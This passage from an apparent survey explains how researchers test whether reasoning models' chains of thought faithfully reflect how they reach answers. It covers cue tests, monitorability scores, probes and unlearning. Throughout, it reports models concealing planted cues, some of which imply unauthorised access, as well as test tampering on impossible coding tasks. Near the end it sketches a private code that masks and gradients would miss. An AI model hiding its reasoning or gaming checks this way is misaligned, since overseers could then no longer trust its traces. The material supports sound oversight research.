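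The condition with no text is still useful. In this example the filler did slightly worse than an empty trace, which suggests that the filler itself caused some disruption. Long runs of dots are particularly suspect. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole trace with a single "..." because earlier work found non-repeating filler more reliable, but this replacement no longer matches the trace's length. Neutral prose can avoid repetition and match the length, if it contains nothing relevant to the question.

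### Are these scores accuracy in disguise?

Lanham and colleagues used the simplest version of early answering to compare models of different sizes. This version checks whether a model gives the same answer with and without a trace. On seven of eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. They concluded that larger and more capable models often produce less faithful reasoning.

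Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) challenged that use of the score in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. A multiple-choice question has one correct answer, so a model that is right both with and without a trace gives the same answer both times. The larger model was 96% accurate on ARC-Easy in both conditions, so its two answers had to match on at least about 92% of questions, whether or not it relied on the trace.

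Weak models can also get matching answers because they favour one letter whatever the question. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the share of matching answers by how often the model picked the same letter after they shuffled the options. Across three families of open models, accuracy explained 2.5% of the variance in the original score and 74% in the corrected one. The researchers concluded that the rate of changed answers is a poor measure of faithfulness.

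The 74% overstates their case because the correction builds in a link to accuracy. A model that always picks A has matching and shuffling rates of 1, so it scores 1. A model that always answers four-option questions correctly also has a matching rate of 1, but it picks the same letter after shuffling only about a quarter of the time, so it scores about 4. The more accurate model therefore looks less faithful partly because its denominator is smaller.

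The objection holds even without that statistic. A model that can answer easy questions unaided will score low on any test of whether it needs the trace, including CIR. The low score is partly a real finding, since the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning for those questions. But it doesn't show that the model ignores what it writes. Bentham and colleagues suggest that capable models may hold the same information in their weights as in their traces, in which case either could support the answer.

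By contrast, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used traces that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and found that 69% of the unfaithful ones had wrong answers. Checking whether the answer was wrong identified unfaithful traces at least as well as any of the purpose-built metrics they tested. Among traces with wrong answers, none of those metrics did detectably better than chance. This exposes a serious gap in the work of Ye and colleagues and of Jia and Mu, who tested only traces that had led to correct answers.

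A measure of dependence need not track accuracy, however. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measure how far each step depends on earlier text that does not logically support it. Their unfaithfulness score had a weak or inconsistent relationship with correctness but was consistently higher when the model was less certain. A study that uses the simpler tests to follow CIR across training should also report the model's accuracy without a trace at each checkpoint. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a fall in CIR means that the model has stopped using its reasoning or only that the questions have become easy for it.

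### What high and low scores allow one to conclude

A high score, backed by a content control, is good evidence that the trace's content helped determine the answer. It does not show that the trace is sound or complete, or that anyone else could follow it. Yu and colleagues point out that an answer can depend strongly on steps that are vague or leave out key parts. In the worked example, a CIR of 0.37 makes it unlikely that the model had settled on 418 at the start. But the largest jump in probability comes with the false 78, which the model may have written because of the professor's guess.

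A low score is evidence that the model could reach the same answer without that part of the trace, so an overseer cannot rely on the model needing to write its reasoning down. The trace may still be accurate. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after the conclusion can be faithful. The CIR of 0.0004 is consistent with a model that copied the professor's guess, or with one that made the 17 × 4 slip internally and then wrote out what it had done. To distinguish the two, a researcher has to remove that guess from the prompt rather than edit the trace.

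## Tests that plant a cue and check whether the trace admits it

A cue test changes the prompt and lets the model write its own trace. It has four steps:

1. Ask the question plain and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the case only if the answer moves to the one in the cue.
4. Have a judge, usually another model, read the second trace and decide whether it acknowledges the cue.

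The verbalisation rate is the share of kept cases in which the trace acknowledges the cue.

Suppose the model answers 408 when the prompt asks only for 17 × 24, and 418 when the prompt adds the professor's guess. The test keeps the case and marks it as unacknowledged, because the trace never mentions the professor. If the model had also answered 418 to the plain question, it would appear to make the slip on 17 × 4 without the cue, and the test would drop the case. One pair of runs can still mislead, because a model that makes this slip in one run out of twenty will sometimes make it in the cued run by chance, and the test will then attribute the answer to the professor's guess.

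### How often reasoning models mention the cue

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, which Barez and colleagues describe, they reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, neither of which was a reasoning model in the current sense, then often chose that position when it was wrong. Their traces gave reasons for the wrong answer but never mentioned the order. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

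In 2025 Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran the test on two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Some of their cues were innocuous, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an option, or made-up metadata containing the answer. Others implied misconduct, such as a message that told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the system and gave it the answer. Averaged over all the cues, Claude mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it used one, and R1 in 39%. For the group of cues that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that omitted the cue were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for brevity does not explain the omissions. Outcome-only training raised Claude's rates at first, but they soon levelled off.

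Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to twelve open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a cue and then with each of six cues, all pointing to a wrong answer. The text cues changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that 69.7% of the traces for those answers acknowledged the cue. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation. Young also used a second classifier that searched each trace for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three judge models.

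| Cue | What the prompt adds | Acknowledged, by the Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor | An expert at Stanford believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags that contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
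| Unauthorised access | A leaked answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth cue moved the target answer to position A. It changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of this comparison.

The professor is the most acknowledged cue according to the phrase search but the second least acknowledged according to the Sonnet judge. The phrase search accepts any trace that reports what the professor believes, while the Sonnet judge had to decide whether the trace depended on the cue to reach its answer. Most of these models do mention the professor, so the disagreement is over how many present the professor's opinion as a reason. *Lie to Me*'s conclusion that social pressure produces the least acknowledgement holds only under the stricter definition. The choice of classifier also changes the ranking of models (Qwen3.5-27B is seventh by one and first by the other), a problem Young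 discusses in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026).

Studies differ in what they count as acknowledging a cue. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) plants numbers in school arithmetic problems, such as a sign showing 72 in a problem whose answer is 71. Under its rubric, a trace that quotes the planted number without rejecting it gets no credit for acknowledging the bias. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model. Young reported 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Anthropic reported 39%. He suggests that his cues were more explicit, that his judge applied a broader definition, and that the model may have changed between the two studies.

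*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compares preferences given in the user's message with preferences given in tool output. On all fifteen models, traces mentioned acting on the preference more often when it came from the user, and more often when it was explicit. Tests that put the cue in the user's message may therefore overestimate how faithful traces are in agents, which get much of their information through tools.

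Models mention the cue much less often in the final answer than in the trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the traces and answers separately for keywords tied to each cue. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases, the keywords appeared in the trace but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4% of cases, in neither in 11.8%, and in the answer alone in 0.5%. GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers.

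*Lie to Me* interprets this gap as models suppressing what they know, but the data don't establish that. A short answer omits most of a trace of several thousand tokens. The keywords also include ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which a long trace may well contain by chance. For the consistency cue, at least 72% of traces contained a keyword, but the Sonnet judge found an acknowledgement in only 35.5%. The safer conclusion is that someone monitoring only answers would miss most of the acknowledgements models make.

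### Scoring the monitor

A verbalisation rate does not account for false alarms, so a judge that found an acknowledgement in every trace would produce a perfect rate. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), use a monitorability score that also penalises the monitor for flagging a property that is absent. Their three kinds of evaluation differ in how the researchers know the right answer.

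Intervention evaluations are cue tests with repeated sampling. The researchers run each prompt many times with and without a change, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the model. Some changes plant an answer, while others are more natural, such as adding a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case. The researchers tell the monitor that every run included the change, even when it didn't, so the monitor has to rely on what the model wrote.

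Process evaluations use questions with few known routes to the answer. For one physics problem about the speed of a muon, experts listed three acceptable routes, each with the theorems it needs. A model that answers correctly almost certainly took one of these routes, and the monitor has to find that route in the trace. The researchers discarded questions that needed only straightforward arithmetic.

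Outcome-property evaluations label each run from the model's actions, without reading the trace. For example, if a coding task is impossible and the model's code passes all the tests anyway, the model must have tampered with something, and the monitor has to detect this. These evaluations are the closest to how developers intend to use monitoring, but their labels depend on the task really being impossible.

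The score, g-mean², is the true positive rate (the share of real cases the monitor flags) multiplied by the true negative rate (the share of other cases it leaves alone). A monitor that catches 60% of the real cases and clears 90% of the rest scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. One that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. Unlike accuracy, the score does not change just because the behaviour becomes rarer, which matters when comparing models or checkpoints. Process evaluations have no reliable negatives, because a model with a wrong answer may have chosen a valid route and made a mistake along the way, so Guan and colleagues set the true negative rate to 1 for these evaluations.

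Intervention evaluations need a correction, because some answers would have matched the cue anyway. Guan and colleagues illustrate it with a four-option question that the model can only guess at. Without a cue it picks a given option 25% of the time. With a cue, suppose it follows the cue 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so that its answer matches in 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 85% of runs. Nobody can tell which of the matching answers the cue produced, but the two rates give a minimum share:

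(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 = 0.71.

The monitor's corrected true positive rate is 1 if it flags at least 71% of the matching answers, and proportionally lower if it flags fewer. If it flags 42%, the corrected rate is 0.42 / 0.71, or about 0.6. The true negative rate is the geometric mean of the rates for runs without the cue and for cued runs whose answers did not match. If both are 0.9, the score is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54.

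The correction is generous to the monitor. In this example the cue produced 94% of the matching answers (0.80 / 0.85), but a monitor that missed almost a quarter of them could still get a perfect score. The correction is even more lenient when the cue is weak. If the cue raises the matching rate from 50% to 55%, the monitor needs to flag only 9% of matches to get a perfect score. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend questions on which the model would rarely give the cued answer without the cue. For example, 17 × 24 works better as an open-ended question than as multiple choice, because a model has little reason to answer 418 unless something has suggested it.

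Small effects can also be pure noise. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), the same team began using 60% of the runs to select questions on which the cue has a clear effect, and the rest to compute the score. This removed an apparent fall in monitorability late in one reinforcement learning run, which had come from questions where the cue no longer had an effect.

Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and found that most of the reasoning models they tested were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. A monitor that saw only the trace did much better than one that saw only actions and answers. Others have begun to use the released evaluations. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the Beam model matches GLM-5.3-Flash on the process tasks.

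### Does silence about a cue mean the trace is unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace that omits the cue is not necessarily unfaithful. A trace compresses an enormous computation into a few sentences and has to leave things out, so a missing cue may only show that the trace is incomplete. They ran cue tests on three small open models and found, as others had, that when the cue changed the answer, at least 80% of the traces didn't mention it. They then ran other tests on the traces that omitted the cue.

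Many traces that didn't mention the cue still looked faithful on some tests. Replacing these silent traces with three dots changed the answer in up to 60% of cases, depending on the model and cue. Another test trains the model to forget a single step and checks whether its answer changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the silent traces that could be tested this way contained a step that changed the answer when the model forgot it.

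They also divided the cue's effect between the two routes from prompt to answer. In the running example, this means measuring the probability of 418 under three combinations of prompt and trace. The numbers here are invented:

| Prompt | Trace | Probability of 418 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Written without the professor | 0.02 |
| With the professor | Written without the professor | 0.10 |
| Plain | Written with the professor | 0.90 |

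The direct effect of the cue is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08, and the indirect effect, through the trace, is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88. For the professor cue, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect clearly above zero in all three small models, although the traces did not mention the cue. Whether the direct or indirect effect was larger depended on the model, the task and the cue.

This is good evidence that traces can affect answers even when they don't mention the cue. It is weaker evidence that the model follows the reasoning in those traces, because it may only be copying the conclusion they state. It also doesn't show that such a trace tells the reader why the model answered as it did. The derivation with the false 78 fails the completeness standard that Barez and colleagues set for a faithful trace, while Zaman and Srivastava would call it incomplete rather than unfaithful. This is a disagreement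 about terminology that could remain even if they agreed on every measurement. Either way, an auditor who wants to know where the 418 came from needs the missing fact.

Another of Zaman and Srivastava's arguments is less convincing. They sampled many traces per question and computed the chance that at least one of *k* would mention the cue. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor cue, this chance came close to 0.9 at *k* = 16, and they take the steady rise as a sign that the model was compressing its reasoning rather than hiding anything. But this chance rises with *k* for any model that ever mentions the cue. A model that mentioned it at random in 13% of its traces would reach 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89. For the metadata cue and black squares marking an option, the small models' curves stayed nearly flat. Zaman and Srivastava argue that random mentions would have made the curves rise similarly for every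 cue, but random mentions would also produce flat curves for any cue the models almost never mention.

Their judge model was also poor at recognising acknowledgements. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated two of the tests using only traces that contained no word from the cue, and the conclusions held.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, accepts that traces omit cues but questions whether the omissions matter for safety. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) points out that a model can use "the answer is A" without writing anything, so failing to mention such a cue is weak evidence about behaviour that takes planning. METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that had whole-number answers and that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer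 almost certainly came from the cue. It also wrote harder cues, such as a note giving the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not work out without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three where the trace plausibly showed neither the working nor any mention of the clue. Under a stricter standard that required the trace to mention the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. However, a detector given the question and the model's output, but not the clue, identified 99.3% of the runs that used the clue and cleared 96.2% of the others, which would give a g-mean² of about 0.96. It did almost as well on clues the models could use without a trace.

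These results make it much less likely that a model could carry out long hidden reasoning and leave no sign of it in the trace. Two features of the design may have made detection easier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models use them, which it acknowledges may have led to more mentions. The traces that used clues also came from problems the model could not solve, while the comparison traces came from problems it had solved at least once, so the detector could have done better partly by judging how hard the problem was.

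A trace can also mention a cue that made no difference to the answer, and a judge that checks only for mentions will count it as faithful. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) raises this problem for methods that alter a model's internal activity to make it acknowledge cues more often. The added mentions may misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

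### Influences nobody planted

A cue test can find only the influence the researcher chose. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead ask a model both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", without planting a cue. A model that answers yes to both, or no to both, has contradicted itself.

When asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs, in one case arguing that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Other models changed the facts between the two versions of a question, for instance by giving a film different release dates.

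The researchers built 4,834 such pairs and sampled ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model's answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

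By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04% (two pairs). Newer models have since replaced all four.

The last figure and the 25% verbalisation rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet seem inconsistent partly because they have different denominators. Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all the pairs, most of which may involve no bias, while a verbalisation rate covers only answers that a cue has changed. Their test also detects only one kind of influence, a bias towards answering yes or no, and only when it is strong.

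Both traces in a contradictory pair might be faithful. If rewording a question makes the model recall a different release date, each trace could accurately report the date the model used. Arcuschin and colleagues argue that the changes are too systematic for this explanation, and that the model's internal activity partly encodes the lean toward one answer before the reasoning starts. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

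*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the search for unverbalised biases and tests many candidate concepts instead of a single planted cue. For each concept, its pipeline writes two versions of each input, one that strengthens the concept and one that weakens it. A concept counts as an unverbalised bias if the change shifts the model's yes-or-no decisions significantly in one direction and the model does not cite the concept as a justification. Even a remark that the concept is "not a factor" counts as citing it. The method can detect only biases that involve one of the candidate concepts.

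### Answers that did not move

The third step of the cue test discards every case in which the answer stays the same, and the number discarded depends on the model. In *Lie to Me*, the cues changed 20.2% of MiniMax-M2.5's answers and 44.6% of Qwen3.5-27B's, so the verbalisation rates for these two models are calculated from different sets of questions. The same is true of two checkpoints of one model if training changes how readily it follows cues.

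A cue can also change the reasoning without changing the answer, and *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that the intervention scores exclude such cases by definition. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), the cue changed the answer in 58 of 100 examples and failed to change it in 5. In the other 37, the model had already given the cued answer without the cue. Many steps of the original trace affected the outcome in those 37 examples, but far fewer did when the cue was present.

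In the running example, this would happen if the professor had guessed 408. The model answers 408 with or without the guess, so the test excludes the case. But the model may have multiplied in the plain run and copied the guess in the cued run, while writing the same correct derivation both times.

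## Tests of how information reaches the answer inside the model

Researchers who can run a model themselves can also examine its internal computations to study how it reached its answer in cases that a cue test discards.

### Entropy, information and cause

Jia and colleagues give formal versions of sufficiency, completeness and necessity that don't depend on a planted cue. P, C and A again stand for the prompt, the trace and the answer.

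- **Sufficiency: H(A|C) is low.** H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when two answers are equally likely. The bar means "given", so H(A|C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows the trace.
- **Completeness: I(P;A|C) is close to 0.** I is mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is H(A|C) − H(A|P,C), or how much the prompt would still tell someone who already knows the trace.
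- **Necessity: A depends causally on C.** No amount of reading transcripts can establish this. Someone has to change the trace and see whether the answer changes.

In the earlier example of a hundred runs, every trace ended in 408, but the model answered 418 in the five runs whose prompts contained the professor's guess. H(A|C) is then 0.29 bits, so the trace is close to sufficient. Knowing the prompt removes the remaining uncertainty, so I(P;A|C) is also 0.29 bits, and the shortcut accounts for all of that uncertainty.

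Long traces almost never repeat word for word, so researchers can't count outcomes like this. Jia and colleagues estimate sufficiency by giving the trace to a second model and computing the entropy of its answer. This needs only the text, but entropy doesn't depend on which answer the second model favours. If that model were certain of 408 when the original had answered 418, the trace would still get a perfect score.

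### Blocking attention links

When a language model produces a token, it draws on its internal states at earlier tokens through weighted links called attention. A researcher can block a link by setting its raw score to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Jia and colleagues use this to build two measures:

KL-DE = D_KL( p(A|P,C) ‖ p(A|C) )

KL-Nec = D_KL( p(A|P,C) ‖ p(A|P) )

The first distribution in each formula is the model's normal one. The second comes from blocking the links from the answer to the prompt for KL-DE (direct effect), or from the answer to the trace for KL-Nec (necessity). D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over answers *a* of *p*(*a*) log₂(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)), which is 0 when the two distributions match. A large KL-DE suggests a shortcut from the prompt to the answer, and a large KL-Nec suggests that the answer needed the trace.

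Here are three imagined runs in which the prompt contains the professor's guess and the model answers 418 with a probability of 0.95.

| What happened | Probability of 418, prompt blocked | Probability of 418, trace blocked | KL-DE (bits) | KL-Nec (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model slipped on 17 × 4 and followed its trace | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 3.8 |
| It copied the guess and wrote a derivation ending in 418 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
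| Its trace reached 408, but it answered with the guess | 0.03 | 0.93 | 4.5 | 0.005 |

KL-DE does not detect the copying in the second run because 418 is in both the prompt and the trace, so the model can still read it from the trace when the prompt is blocked.

The mask blocks links from the answer to the prompt, but the model can still read the prompt while it processes the trace. Its internal states at the trace tokens could therefore carry the professor's guess even if the trace never mentions it, and KL-DE would not detect this shortcut.

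Ordinary training also doesn't prepare a model to answer with half its context missing. Blocking the prompt removes the question and any instructions about the answer's format, along with the cue, so a large divergence may reflect disruption from the missing context. KL divergence also has no upper limit, unlike the Jensen-Shannon divergence in CIR. If blocking the trace cuts the probability of 418 from 0.95 to 0.01, KL-Nec is about 6 bits. If the probability falls to 0.0001, KL-Nec is about 12 bits, although the answer has become very unlikely in both cases. Jia and colleagues found that KL-DE behaved erratically when a trained model was almost certain of its answers, and KL-Nec ranked two models in the wrong order in their validation test.

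They suggest these measures for models whose weights are unavailable, but blocking attention requires control over the model's computation, which ordinary access through a provider doesn't give. Substituting an open reference model avoids this problem, but the measures then describe the reference model instead of the original. A reference model that can solve 17 × 24 from the prompt will produce a small KL-Nec even if the original model needed every line of its trace.

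### Gradient shares

A gradient measures how much an output would change if an input changed very slightly. Jia and colleagues compute *g*, the size of the gradient of the answer's loss (a penalty that is high when the model gives the answer a low probability), for each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token as input. Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the total, and Grad-Nec is the trace's share. Suppose only these tokens matter:

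| Part | Size of *g* for each token | Sum | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 17: 0.2; 24: 0.2; professor's 418: 0.6 | 1.0 | Grad-DE = 0.25 |
| Trace | 340: 0.5; 78: 0.7; 418: 1.6 | 2.8 | Grad-Nec = 0.70 |
| Answer | Earlier digits of the answer: 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The answer is more sensitive to the trace than to the prompt, and within the prompt it is most sensitive to the professor's number. Unlike the attention mask, Grad-DE also includes influence that passes through the model's internal states at the trace tokens, because changing a prompt token changes those states even when the trace's words stay fixed.

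Both shares depend on the length of the trace. If the model adds ten tokens of checking with a *g* of 0.1 each, the trace's sum rises to 3.8 and the total to 5.0. Grad-Nec becomes 0.76 and Grad-DE 0.20, although the answer's sensitivity to the professor's guess has not changed. If traces grow longer during training, this effect alone could make them look more faithful.

Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights, and gradients measure only the effect of very small changes. The effect of slightly changing the embedding of 78 may not predict the effect of replacing 78 with 68. When the prompt and the trace both contain 418, changing either one slightly may do little, and the shares then compare two weak effects. Jia and colleagues describe all their measures as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

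On their arithmetic task, they also make larger changes to the professor's number by flipping its sign, doubling it or replacing it at random. They make each change once in the prompt and once in the trace, and record how far each shifts the answer distribution. The trace shift minus the prompt shift, divided by their sum, runs from −1 if only the prompt matters to +1 if only the trace does. This avoids the problem with tiny changes, but it requires a known cue that also appears in the trace.

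### Unlearning a step

A trace with a very low CIR may still accurately report what the model worked out internally. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, look for this kind of match between the trace and what the model has stored:

1. Ask the question with and without a trace, and keep it only if the answers agree.
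2. Take one sentence of the trace and train a copy of the model to make that sentence's content words less likely.
3. Ask the copy the question without a trace.
4. Repeat with a fresh copy for each sentence. If any copy changes its answer, count the trace as faithful.

Across four small models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, 22% to 71% of traces counted as faithful. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, this share was higher than the share found by inserting a mistake into the trace. To check for side effects, the researchers asked each altered model 20 other questions from the same set. On average, 95% to 99.5% of those answers stayed the same, and accuracy on a general knowledge test barely changed.

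Those side effects add up, because a trace had about five sentences and so about five chances to produce a change. For Phi-3 on StrategyQA, the combination with the 22% rate, each edit left 98.2% of the other answers unchanged. Five independent edits would change about 9% of unrelated answers at least once (1 − 0.982⁵). The same calculation gives about 15% for Llama-3.2-3B, far below its 71% rate on those questions. Tutek and colleagues also found that the answer changed more often when the unlearning was more effective, with a correlation of 0.935, and took this as a sign that the traces were generally faithful. But stronger unlearning also does more collateral damage, which would raise the correlation too.

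If the answer does not change after unlearning, that proves little, because the unlearning may have failed or the model may have had another way to the same answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds. The first step also excludes every question on which the trace changes the answer, and those are the questions where reasoning matters most. The method requires access to the model's weights and a separate round of training for every sentence. It would be hard to apply to 17 × 24, since arithmetic is harder to unlearn than facts.

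### Reading the answer before the trace ends

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the final answer, from a model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally at each token). It requires access to those activations and a set of completed runs to learn from. Ye and colleagues note that a probe tests whether information is present, regardless of whether the model uses it.

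In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) probed five models with up to 9 billion parameters at the last token before the trace. They scored new questions using the difference between the average activations for runs that ended in "yes" and runs that ended in "no". The AUC is the chance that a random "yes" run scores above a random "no" run, so guessing gives 0.5. It was at least 0.98 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for sports, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logic, where writing a trace improved accuracy most.

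They then steered the model by adding the "yes" or "no" direction to its activations as it wrote. This flipped more answers than adding unrelated directions of the same size, and some traces included false facts that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. However, they kept steering while the model wrote its answer, so part of the effect may have been on the final word alone. On the one reasoning model they tried, probes had some success but steering had little.

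Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report a similar result for decisions about whether to call an external tool. A probe could sometimes decode the decision before the first token of reasoning, and steering flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark.

Larger reasoning models show the same dependence on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied three methods to traces from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B: a probe that pools activations from all the tokens so far, a prompt that forces an immediate answer, and a monitor that checks whether the text so far has indicated an answer. They compared how quickly the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose along the trace. For R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and 0.012 on the graduate-level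 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that level. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative". Backtracking and similar turns were less than half as common per step in those traces, which suggests that expressed changes of mind often reflect real uncertainty.

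In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a model settles on its answer. They cut traces after each sentence, forced an answer and found the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics, that increase was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. Across four sets of problems, it came 13–23% of the way through the trace for one Gemma 4 model and 43–68% of the way through for gpt-oss-20b. A probe trained on mathematics could detect from activations whether the model had settled, including on logic and science questions, but it was often late. On mathematics, it detected the change at the exact sentence in only 4% to 27% of traces, depending on the model.

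Scalena and colleagues conclude that the sentences after the jump have little to no influence on the answer. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed numbers after it. The comparison is uneven because they deleted everything after the early part when they changed it, but left the early part intact when they changed the late part. Changing half the numbers in the late part also changed 28% of answers, which suggests that this part has more than a little influence.

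Other studies find little sign of an early answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two Qwen 2.5 models after the first step on school mathematics problems, and they already had the answer in fewer than 5% of the cases they eventually got right. Mendi and Bent probed their model's activations for its decision whether to speak in a group conversation. The probe's AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three-quarters of the trace and reached 0.976 at the end. A classifier that saw only the text of the conversation scored 0.631, so the early activations added almost no information about the decision beyond what was in the input.

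That text-only comparison is useful because a model's answer can be predictable before the model has settled on it. Anyone who knows the subject could predict most of R1's answers to easy questions from the questions alone. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) similarly points out that an early readout of a model's decision to refuse a request is not in itself a failure, since some prompts are clear enough to decide at once.

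### When a readable answer is not yet a decision

A probe may also pick up the word the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained two probes on the same activations from Qwen3.5-4B, taken just before the trace first named a wrong candidate. One predicted the candidate the model was about to name and was right 96.6% of the time. The other predicted the final answer and was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. The final answer became easy to predict only just before the model wrote it, with accuracy rising from 18% sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named the answer to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

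They also replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The model then named the second candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of runs, compared with 0.3% without the replacement.

The order reversed when the researchers tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions. The probe for the final answer beat a fixed guess by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next option mentioned beat it by 23. The probe could predict the final answer before the trace had named any option. On questions the model got wrong, it predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it wasn't just detecting the correct answer. The two experiments differed in model, task, positions and type of probe, and an attempt to separate the effects of these differences failed because some of the probes did not train properly.

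An answer that is present early may not be final. On the anachronism questions, Cox and colleagues found that replacing the trace with dots changed at most 20% of each model's answers, but a misleading trace changed more than half. The models had an answer available before they wrote anything, but the trace could still change it. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer has a related weakness, because the prompt may make the model commit when it would otherwise have kept deliberating.

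### Dependence and meaning

None of these measures shows that the words of a trace mean to the model what they mean to a reader. If the model writes 17 × 4 = 78 only to reach the professor's number, the line does not report a multiplication, but H(A|C) and KL-DE can still be low, KL-Nec can be large, and most of the gradient can fall on the trace.

A private code would be a more extreme case. If a model wrote "carefully" whenever it was going to answer 418 and "step by step" whenever it was going to answer 408, its answer could depend entirely on those words. The entropy measure offers some protection, because a second model that hadn't been trained on the code would remain uncertain about the answer. The masks and gradients would not expose the code, since they show only that the answer depends on certain tokens.

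Unlearning targets the content of a reasoning step, but the steps that affect the model's answer when unlearned are often not the ones people think support it. When Tutek and colleagues asked participants to rate how well individual steps supported the model's answer, the ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning those steps.

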